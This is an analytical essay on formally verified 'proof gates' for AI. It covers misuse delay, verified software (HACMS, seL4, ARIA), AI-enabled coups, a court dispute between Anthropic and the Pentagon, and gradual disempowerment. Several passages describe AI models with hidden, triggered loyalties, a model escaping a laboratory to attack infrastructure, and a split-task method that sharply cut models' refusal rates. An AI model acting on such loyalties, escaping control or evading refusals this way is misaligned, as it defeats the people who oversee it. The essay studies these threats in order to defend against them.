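A gate on closed models mostly delays misuse. Suppose a dangerous ability appears in closed models, reaches open ones g months later, and stays dangerous for D months in total, until defenders have adapted to it. If the danger is constant over those D months and every closed model has a perfect gate, the gates prevent misuse for the first g months. With g = 6 and D = 24, they prevent a quarter of the harm. The share is smaller if only some closed models have gates. The delay is more valuable if defenders use it well, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview, because their work also shortens D.

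Some observers think the delay is already too short to matter much. The June 2026 Risky Business News newsletter *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* discusses a warning from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. It interprets the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep malicious actors from getting powerful offensive AI, and it endorses that view.

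Tegmark and Omohundro propose dealing with open models by putting the gate in the hardware. If chips ran only programs that carried a proof of compliance, a downloaded model would be subject to the same rules as any other. Every maker of powerful chips would have to follow a global standard, and the standard would not affect chips that people already own. The scheme would also require proofs about the downloaded models themselves, which are large neural networks of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro thought too messy to verify easily.

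A gate on a DNA synthesiser is less exposed to this problem. An open-weight model can design a sequence, but somebody still has to make the DNA, and a gated synthesiser will refuse to make it no matter which AI designed it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting defences where attackers use an AI's output, as email scanners do for phishing, and they note that the hardest steps for a bioterrorist are physical ones, such as obtaining materials and growing cells. The criminal with the encryption program needs no such machine but does need a way into the hospital's network, so a proof about the hospital's own software may be more useful.

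## Does verified software protect the targets of attackers who use no gate?

To encrypt the hospital's files, the criminal first has to get the program running on the hospital's computers, for example through a buffer overflow. Suppose the hospital's mail server reserves memory for 256 characters of a sender's name but never checks the name's length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, and a carefully chosen one can make the server run the criminal's instructions. The criminal could find such a flaw with the help of an open-weight AI, whose outputs don't have to pass through a gate.

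Now suppose the server's supplier has proved that no input can make the server write outside the memory it has reserved. The proof covers every input the criminal could choose, including any that a stolen or downloaded AI might come up with, so it holds whichever AI the criminal uses.

A proof gate can therefore check the target's software instead of the attacker's weapon. If an AI writes server software for a hospital, and the hospital installs it only with a checked proof, the specification comes from the likely victim, who wants to rule out the harm.

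The formula f = r × c × w × p also applies to cyberattacks if r is the share of harm that comes through software flaws, c is the share of that harm aimed at software with proofs, and p is the share of what remains that the specification rules out. Ammann's May 2026 call for research proposals estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks involves no phishing, other deception or tampering with suppliers, so this calculation uses r = 0.35. With invented values of c = 0.2, w = 1 and p = 0.9, f is about 0.06, only slightly above the 0.05 for gates on the attacker's AI. Perfect coverage (c = 1) would raise f to about 0.3, compared with 0.1 for those gates.

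This changes the answer for a researcher mainly concerned with misuse. Gates on AI models fail mostly because the criminal writes the specification or picks another model, and better proof technology fixes neither problem. Defenders mainly lack software with proofs, which AI can help to write. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* similarly expects safeguards on AI models to help with the most advanced cyber abilities, but argues that society also needs wider protection. All this applies only to cyberattacks, though. Verified software offers little to a researcher who worries mostly about engineered biological viruses or propaganda, because neither needs a software bug.

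### Why patching falls behind

AI has made finding software flaws much faster. According to Ammann's call for proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and its developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high-severity. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports that AI testing exposed more than 1,300 vulnerabilities in 18 UK government departments.

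Some of the flaws AI finds are very old. Ammann mentions one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that survived 27 years of expert attention. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes a backlog of known patches that defenders have not yet installed, which gives attackers time. The letter argues that AI bug-finders help attackers and defenders about equally, but only defenders have to get a fix through testing schedules and onto old machines. A simple calculation supports this argument. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws, and each side independently finds 90 per cent of them. The attacker then knows about 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 flaws that the defender has missed. If both sides improve to 99 per cent, the expected number falls to about one, but there is still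 a 63 per cent chance that the attacker knows at least one flaw the defender has missed, which may be enough for an attack.

If both sides use the same AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. The outcome then depends on whether the hospital installs the fix before the criminal uses the flaw. A proof that rules out buffer overflows removes every flaw of that kind before either side searches for one.

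### The HACMS attack tests

The best evidence that this works against skilled attackers comes from HACMS, a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two optional pilots. The threat model assumed that attackers had complete knowledge of the design and source code but no physical access, and that the hardware worked correctly.

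DARPA hired professional attackers, the Red Team, and first gave them six weeks with the original vehicles. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator's commands, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

In the first of three 18-month phases, the researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They wrote much of it in Ivory, a restricted programming language designed to prevent memory errors such as buffer overflows. They proved three properties of the whole system:

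- The software is memory-safe, so attacks like the one on the hospital's mail server don't work.
- It discards every radio message that is malformed or doesn't come with the right credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually gets to the motor controller.

Given another six weeks and all the source code and design documents, the Red Team failed to disrupt the quadcopter by radio. This result is impressive but hard to interpret, because the original quadcopter had no security at all. Checking credentials would have stopped the earlier hijacking without any proofs. HACMS compared verified software with an insecure product, not with a quadcopter that good engineers had secured without proofs.

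In the second, more demanding phase, the researchers added an unverified camera application running on Linux, an ordinary operating system, because few real systems can replace all their software. The application shared a computer with the verified code that communicated with the ground. Only seL4 separated them. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and which may communicate.

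seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C and some 480,000 lines of proof. Its developers proved that the code does what its specification requires, and that a program can't change or learn another program's data without permission. They also proved that the compiled machine code keeps the meaning of the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

This time DARPA gave the Red Team administrator access to the Linux side and let them install and run anything. This was like giving the criminal the password to one hospital computer to see whether the attack could spread to the ventilators. After six weeks the Red Team had not broken out of the Linux partition or disrupted the flight of either aircraft. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling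 with the new software.

For the third phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the helicopter inside a set area. They tested it against a disloyal maintenance worker who loaded malicious software and against a camera that arrived with such software already installed. Neither could make the helicopter leave the area.

Some caution is warranted because two of the three authors worked at DARPA, and Fisher now heads ARIA, which is funding similar work. The Red Team also had only six weeks and lacked AI models like those that solved the simulated Zero Energy network. Still, the attackers' skill matters less here than for an ordinary system, because even a cleverer attacker can't find an input that a valid proof has excluded. Such an attacker may well find something that the proof's assumptions leave out, though.

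Work on seL4's proofs continues, partly because some have to be redone for each type of processor. Proofcraft (2026), a company that does this work, announced in August 2026 that it had completed the proof of confidentiality for AArch64, a common type of 64-bit Arm processor. It had finished the AArch64 proof of correctness in 2024 and the proof against unauthorised changes in 2025. It has only begun the proof that the system starts up correctly.

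### ARIA's eight projects

ARIA wants to find out whether AI can make such proofs practical for the software people use. Ammann's programme is spending £22 million on eight projects to produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The projects' goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA turned to this work partly because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

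Ammann's call for proposals describes small teams, typically of two to four people, working in eight-week cycles. Each team declares a component's specification and the attacks it should resist, then spends six weeks building and verifying it. An independent red team that has been able to watch the development then attacks the component for a week. In the last week, everyone reviews the results and the builders choose a new target, which is usually meant to be more ambitious. Each team can expect to spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle.

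The red team has a week to test every team's system, much less than the six weeks DARPA allowed. It will use AI, however, and the repeated attacks should show whether the builders are learning to write better specifications. That may be the more useful result, since a red team that breaks a verified component has probably found a missing clause or a false assumption.

ARIA has published the projects' aims but no results from the attacks. Work was due to begin on 1 September 2026 and the first cycle to end in late October, according to the call, so at most one round of attacks was complete by early December. HACMS therefore remains the main evidence, but it shows little about how quickly AI can extend the method. The projects are due to run until the end of November 2027.

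### Ways round the proof

Most software has no such proofs. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues thought that fully verifying all software was far out of reach and would probably remain so. The most demanding methods were then limited to programs of about 100,000 lines. AI has since made proofs easier to produce. In a 2025 benchmark that Ammann cites, existing models produced verified programs for 82 per cent of the specifications in one language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. Models have improved a good deal since then. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, and nobody has written one for most of the hospital's software.

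Fisher and colleagues recommend verifying the components that protect everything else, such as kernels, compilers, web browsers and cryptographic code. The approach suits a hospital that can't replace its old software, because a verified kernel can confine an unverified program.

Isolation would do less for the hospital's records. The Red Team destroyed the camera application, which was acceptable because the aircraft didn't need it to fly. But if the criminal breaks into an unverified records program, he can encrypt every record that the program is allowed to change, even if a kernel keeps the attack away from the ventilators. Ransomware can be profitable without spreading beyond the first partition.

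Criminals can also get in by deceiving people. A nurse who types a password into a fake login page gives the criminal valid credentials, and the verified server lets the criminal in because its specification requires it to accept them. The quadcopter's software would likewise obey anyone who stole the operator's credentials. By Ammann's own figures, most of the cost of cyberattacks already comes from attacks other than "pure cyber", her term for attacks that only send data to code over a network. If better software makes pure cyber harder, some attackers will switch to other methods, just as some would switch to another AI model if a provider installed a gate.

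She excludes trickery, wrong settings, tampered supplies and physical side channels from her claim that proofs can give defenders the advantage. She replies that defenders could then concentrate on these remaining threats. This seems reasonable, since a hospital that no longer has to rush out so many patches can spend more time training staff and checking settings. Moving to phishing may also take an attacker more effort, because an attack on a widespread software flaw can reach thousands of hospitals at once. AI that writes convincing messages to thousands of nurses could reduce that difference.

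Some attacks don't involve breaking in. The third HACMS property guarantees only that valid messages get a response once they reach the quadcopter, and an attacker can jam the radio to keep them from arriving. Similarly, an attacker could flood the hospital's network with traffic and make its mail server unreachable without violating the server's proven memory safety.

### When a cryptographic assumption fails

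Software that discards messages without the right credentials usually checks them with cryptography, which relies on some calculations being too hard for an attacker. A proof about the code doesn't show that those calculations are hard enough.

RSA, a widely taught method for signing messages, shows what can go wrong. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 33 and 3, but only the operator knows the secret number 7. To sign the message 2, the operator computes 2⁷ = 128 and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. To check it, the aircraft computes 29³ = 24,389 and divides by 33. The remainder is 2, which matches the message, so the aircraft accepts it.

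An attacker who notices that 33 = 3 × 11 can work out the secret and sign any message. Multiplying 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 gives 20, and the secret is 7, the number below 20 that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. Real keys use numbers with hundreds of digits, and the method is safe only while attackers can't factor them or find another shortcut.

Engineers can prove that the aircraft computes these remainders correctly for every message and signature. The proof stays valid after the attacker learns the secret, and the aircraft accepts the forged command, as its specification requires. This failure is a world–specification gap, because people needed the aircraft to obey only its operator, but the specification required it to accept any command whose signature passes the calculation.

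On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so RSA is only an illustration here. They said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public. Any security proof that assumed those algorithms were strong has therefore always rested on a false assumption. Rechecking the proof or testing the code for bugs would not have revealed this.

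Anthropic and OpenAI describe attempts to break cryptographic systems as best practice, because people come to trust such systems when the attempts fail. Even a fully verified communication system therefore depends partly on a kind of testing, which can always miss a flaw that a better attacker would find.

The remedy is to change the algorithm. The newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they first intended. Anyone with verified code for an affected algorithm will need new code and new proofs.

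Some guarantees survive a failure of this kind. seL4's separation of programs doesn't rely on cryptography, and neither does memory safety. An attacker who forged a command to the HACMS helicopter would get past the radio check, but the geofence should still keep the helicopter inside its area, unless a command can change that area.

### Is this AI safety work?

Making a hospital's mail server more secure does not make any AI more honest or easier to control, so researchers disagree about whether such work counts as AI safety.

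Ammann counted this protection among the main benefits of guaranteed safe AI, because secure infrastructure would make it harder for hostile people and AIs to cause havoc. Hatfield-Dodds replied that better software security would be valuable, and that AI might make it affordable, but that it is not really an AI safety agenda, although it can be part of one. Behind this reply is a complaint that advocates argue that proofs are feasible by citing well-understood areas such as software, but argue that proofs are important by citing the dangers of advanced AI, many of which lie outside those areas.

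Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on formal methods and AI security, accepts much of this. Dougherty doesn't expect anyone to prove a large AI model correct, treats proofs as one imperfect layer of defence among several, and agrees that people have reasons to want secure infrastructure anyway. But Dougherty argues that secure infrastructure would also slow an AI takeover. A model that had copied itself out of a laboratory would have a harder time if it couldn't break into the power grid. The threat of a takeover could also justify far more protection for the grid than would be worth buying against ordinary criminals.

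Another participant in the debate argued that leading AI companies were nowhere near able to stop a determined state from stealing their models, and that a theft could defeat any plan the developer had for using its model safely. Verified software inside those companies would then protect the other safety measures, since a thief can remove most of them.

Hatfield-Dodds has a fair point about the arguments for the programme. Evidence that seL4 can confine a hostile program doesn't show that anyone can specify safe behaviour for an AI that advises a government. But the work can still matter for safety. Against misuse, it directly protects people from some of the attacks that AI makes easier. Against misalignment, its value depends on how an AI would gain power. If the AI has to break into computers, every verified system closes a route or at least delays the AI, though Dougherty thinks a sufficiently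 superhuman AI could probably still escape through side channels. Verified software doesn't stop an AI that a grid operator has already put in control, because that AI doesn't need to break in.

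## Do proof gates help or hinder people who would seize power with AI?

A president or a chief executive who wants to seize power may not need to break into any computers, because they already control the ones in their organization. Until now, the difficulty has been that people can refuse orders. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed soon afterwards.

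Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate used to be a check on seizing power. Someone with access to an AI's training could give it a hidden loyalty to one person while it appears to serve an institution. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else's. The plotters could be company leaders as well as heads of state.

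A proof gate can block some of the orders that people would have refused, but only those that somebody has ruled out in advance. For example, a legislature could require every armed drone to carry a verified geofence, like the one on the HACMS helicopter, that keeps it away from the parliament building. The drone would then stay away even if a general ordered it there. But it would still help to seize the television station if nobody had fenced that off, whereas a soldier could refuse that order even if nobody had foreseen it.

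A gate does little about exclusive access because it checks what an AI produces, not who may use it. The people who run an AI company can probably start a copy of their best model outside the gate. Much of what plotters would want from the model, such as advice on which officers to approach, is prose that no gate can check. Some defences against misuse also make access more exclusive. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, it kept the model from criminals but also meant fewer people could use it. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing strong AI among several independent parties, which doesn't require proofs.

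### What a plotter gains from reliable AI

Suppose a coup needs 100 people, each with a 5 per cent chance of refusing or warning somebody, and one refusal or warning is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the plot survives with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the plot needs only ten people, and its chance of surviving rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The numbers are invented, and real refusals aren't independent, since one officer's refusal encourages others to refuse.

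The AI is now the plotter's main worry. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it, so a misaligned AI could take power for itself. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI fails or turns on the plotter, the plotter's chance of success falls from 60 to 42 per cent. If the plotter controlled a gate that halved this risk, the chance of success would rise to 51 per cent. Advocates value gates because they let people use an AI they don't trust, which plotters also need to do.

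The theorems a plotter would want may look quite ordinary. For example, engineers could prove that the drones in a fleet act only on commands signed with a certain secret key. This protects the public from hijackers when an accountable commander holds the key, but if a plotter holds it, the same protection keeps anyone else from calling off the drones by radio. Similarly, the HACMS geofence held against a disloyal maintenance worker, but during a coup it could stop a worker who is still loyal to the constitution.

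Control of the specification is therefore a form of power. A president who wants to cut off opponents' payments today has to give an order, which officials can leak, delay or challenge in court. With a gate, the president only has to change one clause of the specification, and the change reaches every office that uses it. Someone who controls the checker doesn't need to change the clause, because a rigged checker can accept whatever one person submits.

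Proof gates probably give plotters only a modest advantage so far. Governments have used unverified software to repress people, and a plotter can test an AI instead of demanding proofs. A gate also can't prove what a plotter might most want to know, such as whether a drone can tell protesters from loyal troops. The advantage would grow if gates became standard throughout the state and one office controlled all their specifications.

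### Hidden loyalties behind valid proofs

Suppose an engineer trains the payments company's AI to serve the finance director in secret. For two years the AI writes honest scripts, and the gate checks 10,000 valid proofs. These proofs are not evidence that the AI serves the company, because each is about a script, and a secretly disloyal AI can write correct scripts as easily as an honest one. If the AI acts on its secret loyalty only after a certain phrase or date, ordinary tests will probably miss it too. Ruling out a secret loyalty would take a formal definition of loyalty and a proof about the model's weights.

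The hidden loyalty matters much less if every consequential output goes through the gate. When the director asks for a script that skims a cent from each transfer, the AI has to prove that the script leaves third parties' balances unchanged. No such proof exists, so the gate rejects the script and the company keeps its money, even though it never learns that its AI is disloyal.

This protection depends on a complete specification, and it doesn't cover inaction. A coup may need the defences to fail for only an hour. If an air-defence AI secretly serves a general, it can return no plan during that hour, and the operators can't tell this from a genuine failure to find a proof. The AI can also favour the general when choosing among plans that would pass, or when helping draft the next specification.

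A disloyal AI that helps train its successors could also pass its loyalty on to them through the training data, and nobody has a formal specification that would distinguish such data from ordinary data. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties. Gates can limit the damage if an audit misses a hidden loyalty, but they can't replace the audits.

### Limits that a ruler cannot lift alone

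Gates can also hinder a power-seeker if other people have a say in the specification or can at least see it. The simplest measure is to publish it. If the payments company's specification is public, anyone who can read it can look for the clause that blocks the president's opponents. The clause may mention only "accounts on the ministry's list", which looks like a routine measure against fraud, so the list has to be open to inspection too. Readers also need a way to confirm that the gate uses the published text, and enough freedom to complain about it.

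A stronger measure is to require several people's approval for any change. The gate could hold the public keys of five officials and accept a new specification only if three of them have signed it. Engineers can prove that the gate's software follows this rule because it concerns only signatures. If a plotter has a 20 per cent chance of winning over each official, independently of the others, the chance of winning over at least three is about 6 per cent. Requiring all five signatures would lower it to 0.03 per cent, but one absent official could then block an urgent change. If each official is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, a change that needs all five signatures fails about 41 per cent of the time, while one that needs three fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

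This arithmetic doesn't hold if one president appoints all five officials, because their loyalties are then no longer independent. The rule must also apply to switching off or replacing the gate, or the plotter will do that instead. Somebody other than the plotter has to guard the machines.

A tamper-evident record lets outsiders detect changes to it. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous entry, which is a short number computed from that entry's contents. If somebody alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. Correcting entry 501 changes its fingerprint too, so every later entry must also be changed. Anyone who kept a copy of yesterday's last fingerprint can therefore tell if somebody has rewritten the earlier entries. The copies have to be beyond the plotter's reach, and the record doesn't cover actions that bypassed the gate. It also does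 little good unless somebody reads it in time, because it is little threat to a plotter who has already taken power.

Governments will want to keep military software secret. Zero-knowledge proofs can partly reconcile that secrecy with outside inspection, because they convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again, and a friend says whether he swapped them. A bluffing friend would be right half the time, so the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. The man ends up convinced that the colours differ, but he doesn't know which ball is red.

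A defence ministry could also publish only a fingerprint of its drone software and prove to a parliamentary committee that the software with that fingerprint respects the geofence. The committee would need to know the specification but not the code. It would also need evidence that the drones actually run that software. Ammann lists this link between proof and system among the problems that ARIA's programme is meant to solve, and says that existing zero-knowledge methods need further work before they suit the scale involved. She adds that the value of a proof depends on "the set of parties willing to act on it". If the committee can't ground the drones, finding a violation won't prevent anything.

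### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American courts have already faced the question of who may limit a government's use of AI, in a dispute that involves no coup. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, was using Anthropic's model Claude under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

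Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In March 2026 he designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, which excluded it from military contracts.

Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, though she noted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to the trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that the law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried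 out through deceptive means". CCIA supported Anthropic in court, and its commentary criticizes the ruling.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

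The "veto" was only a contract term. The District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce its policy technically, see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. A proof gate containing the supplier's clauses would have been a real veto. For example, a gate could enforce a clause that no weapon fires without a named officer's signed approval of that target, although it couldn't check whether the officer had looked carefully. A clause against mass surveillance would be harder to write, because the gate would need a way to identify Americans and a threshold for how many searches count as "mass".

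Such a gate would also have made the government's fears more realistic. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. If a contract term was enough for these judges to see a supplier as a risk, they would presumably see a greater risk in one that installed a gate the Pentagon could not override. Companies therefore have reason not to offer the US military such a gate while the ruling stands.

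The dispute also shows how officials may react to shared approval in an emergency. A Pentagon official said Anthropic's leaders told the department in a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. The company was offering flexibility, but the official described the offer as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Officials would probably say the same of a rule requiring three signatures, unless the rule came from a law and the signatories were always on call.

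A gate that the Pentagon controlled would address a different worry, the hidden-loyalty problem in which the model secretly serves its supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. The government had argued that such a model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. A gate would let the military check Claude's formal outputs without trusting Anthropic. But it would also let the military use Claude for anything the military's own specification allowed, so it would not help people who worry about the government.

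Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding what the military may do. Amodei had written of the need to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Both worries are reasonable, since a company that can disable an army's AI has dangerous power, and so does a government that can use AI for anything it considers lawful. A clause written by a legislature and overseen by a court would address both worries better than a clause from either party. Congress has not written one in this dispute, and the two rulings interpret procurement laws and the Constitution but do not address what limits military AI should have.

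Courts also differ in how quickly and boldly they act. Lin issued a preliminary injunction in March, within weeks of the designation, as Roger Parloff noted for Lawfare. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. A plotter could act during a war in the hope of similar deference, so people designing a safeguard that relies on judges to lift or enforce a clause should not assume that judges will always intervene in time.

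### ARIA's work on legitimate specifications

Ammann's programme at ARIA includes a research area, sociotechnical integration, on these institutional problems. She treats a specification as a set of choices about acceptable risks and competing interests, and wants to make those choices legitimate to the people they affect. This requires methods that let diverse groups deliberate about safety specifications, and formulas for combining their preferences even when nobody knows those preferences exactly. She would judge the work successful if it produced a specification "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

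The formulas she has in mind include bargaining solutions, which depend on what each side would get without an agreement. In John Nash's solution, two parties divide a benefit so as to maximise the product of their gains over that fallback. If they are dividing 100 units and neither would get anything without an agreement, each receives 50. If the first party could take 80 units anyway and leave the other with nothing, it receives 90. A ruler who can impose a specification alone has this kind of fallback, so a fair-looking formula would mostly preserve the ruler's advantage. Institutions have to remove that fallback before bargaining can produce anything close to what the public would endorse.

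Ammann appears to see this danger. She asks whether institutions can adopt the technology without losing the channels through which people now keep them roughly in line with their own interests, and what would keep the technology accountable and open to audit and challenge once it is in use. The May 2026 thesis leaves both questions open and does not recommend a particular constitution for a gate. It is still unusual for a formal methods programme to fund this work, which may matter more for power concentration than faster proof search.

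### When a gate starts to help the plotter

Let s be the chance that a plotter controls the specification at the decisive moment. Let a be the amount by which a gate then raises the coup's chance of success, and b the amount by which it lowers that chance if somebody else controls the specification. The gate changes the chance of success by

s × a − (1 − s) × b

This is zero when s = b / (a + b). On average, the gate hinders the plotter when s is below that value and helps the plotter when s is above it.

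In the earlier example, a gate under the plotter's control raised the chance of success from 42 to 51 per cent, so a is 9 percentage points. If a gate under independent control would halve the original 42 per cent to 21, b is 21 points. The gate then helps the plotter only if s is above 21/30, or 70 per cent. If three of five independent officials must sign, s is about 6 per cent, and the gate lowers the coup's chance of success by about 19 points. If the plotter appoints the officials, s is close to 1, and the gate raises the chance of success by about 9 points.

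The result also depends on whether the plotter can use AI without the gate. If the state's forces can easily run ungated AI, an independent gate might lower the plot's chance of success by only one percentage point. The result then changes sign at s = 10 per cent, not far above the 6 per cent for five genuinely independent officials.

An elected leader can also replace initially independent officials one by one. Long, staggered terms would help, as would having the legislature, the courts and the opposition each appoint some of the officials. These arrangements have to exist before anyone tries to seize power. If one person already controls the courts, the legislature and the keys, new gates on the state's systems would make matters worse, because officials who can still delay or leak an order may be the only check left.

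## Can every output be verified while people still lose influence?

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and co-authors, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if nobody plots against them. This differs from a coup, which needs somebody who wants power.

Their argument starts from two reasons institutions serve people. The first is that people vote, buy, complain and protest, and the second is that institutions can't run without them. A state that taxes wages needs citizens who are healthy and educated enough to earn them, and an army needs soldiers who will obey. AI weakens the second reason, because an institution that gets its work from machines loses little by neglecting people. The first reason then weakens too, since governments respect votes partly because angry citizens can strike or refuse orders.

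Losses in one area then cause losses in others. People who earn less have less to spend on products, newspapers and political parties. If AI produces most of what they read and watch, it also shapes what they want from their government. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has reason to pass laws that suit those companies, and such laws may help replace more workers. Kulveit and co-authors think this process could become permanent.

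The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, whose government gets its income from oil or another resource instead of its citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and argues that such governments lose their incentive to look after their people. It also claims that most citizens of these states live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries support the narrower conclusion that a government which doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes can keep them fairly comfortable and still give them little say.

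### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

A proof gate checks one output at a time. Let Sᵢ be the specification for output i, and let T be a requirement on all the outputs together, such as "people still make at least half of the decisions". If all n outputs pass their gates, then S₁, S₂ and so on up to Sₙ all hold. T follows only if somebody also proves that

(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) implies T

Verifying each output separately often doesn't guarantee that their combined effect is acceptable. Suppose an account holds 100 euros, and two cash machines each receive a request for 60. Each machine checks that the withdrawal would leave 40 euros and pays out, so the account ends up 20 euros overdrawn. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) uses withdrawals like these to explain why databases sometimes have to coordinate.

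The same thing can happen with AI agents. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents may together be able to reach a forbidden result that neither can reach alone. For example, one agent might be able to read patients' records but not send anything outside the hospital, while another can send emails but can't read records. If the first can pass text to the second, the records can leak. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. About 43 per cent of the multi-tool tasks Spera examined had a step that needed several capabilities at once, though most such steps are presumably harmless.

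*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* reaches the same conclusion about composition and cites an experiment in which AI models refused 88 to 96 per cent of harmful tasks when they received them whole. When the experimenters divided the tasks into innocent-looking parts and sent each part in a separate session, the models refused only about 6 to 17 per cent.

In these cases somebody can name the bad result, such as an overdrawn account or a leaked record. With gradual disempowerment, every step may look like an improvement, and perhaps nobody is tracking how much influence people have lost in total.

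### A hundred organisations

Suppose 100 organisations each make ten kinds of decision, such as whom to hire, what to charge and which complaints to uphold. At first, people make all 1,000 decisions. Every organisation then adopts the sensible rule of handing over a decision whenever a verified AI system makes fewer errors than the staff. In each organisation, the AI makes fewer errors on nine of the ten decisions, so the number that people make falls from 1,000 to 100.

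No system has violated its specification, and the results are good. Suppose each decision comes up once a month, staff get 4 per cent of them wrong, and the AI gets 1 per cent wrong on the nine kinds it takes over. Errors across all the organisations fall from 40 a month to 13, of which the AI makes nine and the staff four. Each board sees only its own ten decisions and has good reason to be pleased, but no board's records show that the number of decisions staff make each month across all the organisations has fallen from 1,000 to 100.

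The process may not stop at 100. Suppose the staff kept the tenth decision because the AI would have got it wrong 5 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the staff. People who rarely make decisions get out of practice, and if the staff's error rate rises to 6 per cent, the tenth decision also goes to the AI under the rule.

The same rule then discourages organisations from returning decisions to people. A board that wanted people to set prices again would replace a system that errs 1 per cent of the time with staff who now err 6 per cent of the time. The organisations could therefore be unable to reverse the change without accepting worse results, although none of them chose to make it permanent.

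### Could a gate protect the total?

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a standard way for engineers to combine proofs about parts into a proof about a whole. Each part comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about what it will do if the assumption holds. Engineers prove each part separately, then prove that the guarantees satisfy one another's assumptions and together imply the requirement on the whole. Capucci and Myers (2026) develop a general mathematical version of this method in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, with funding from ARIA.

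For example, a tank may be guaranteed not to overflow as long as no more than 60 litres a minute flow in. If the only pump is guaranteed to deliver at most 50 litres a minute, the tank won't overflow, and we can show this without analysing the tank and pump as a single machine.

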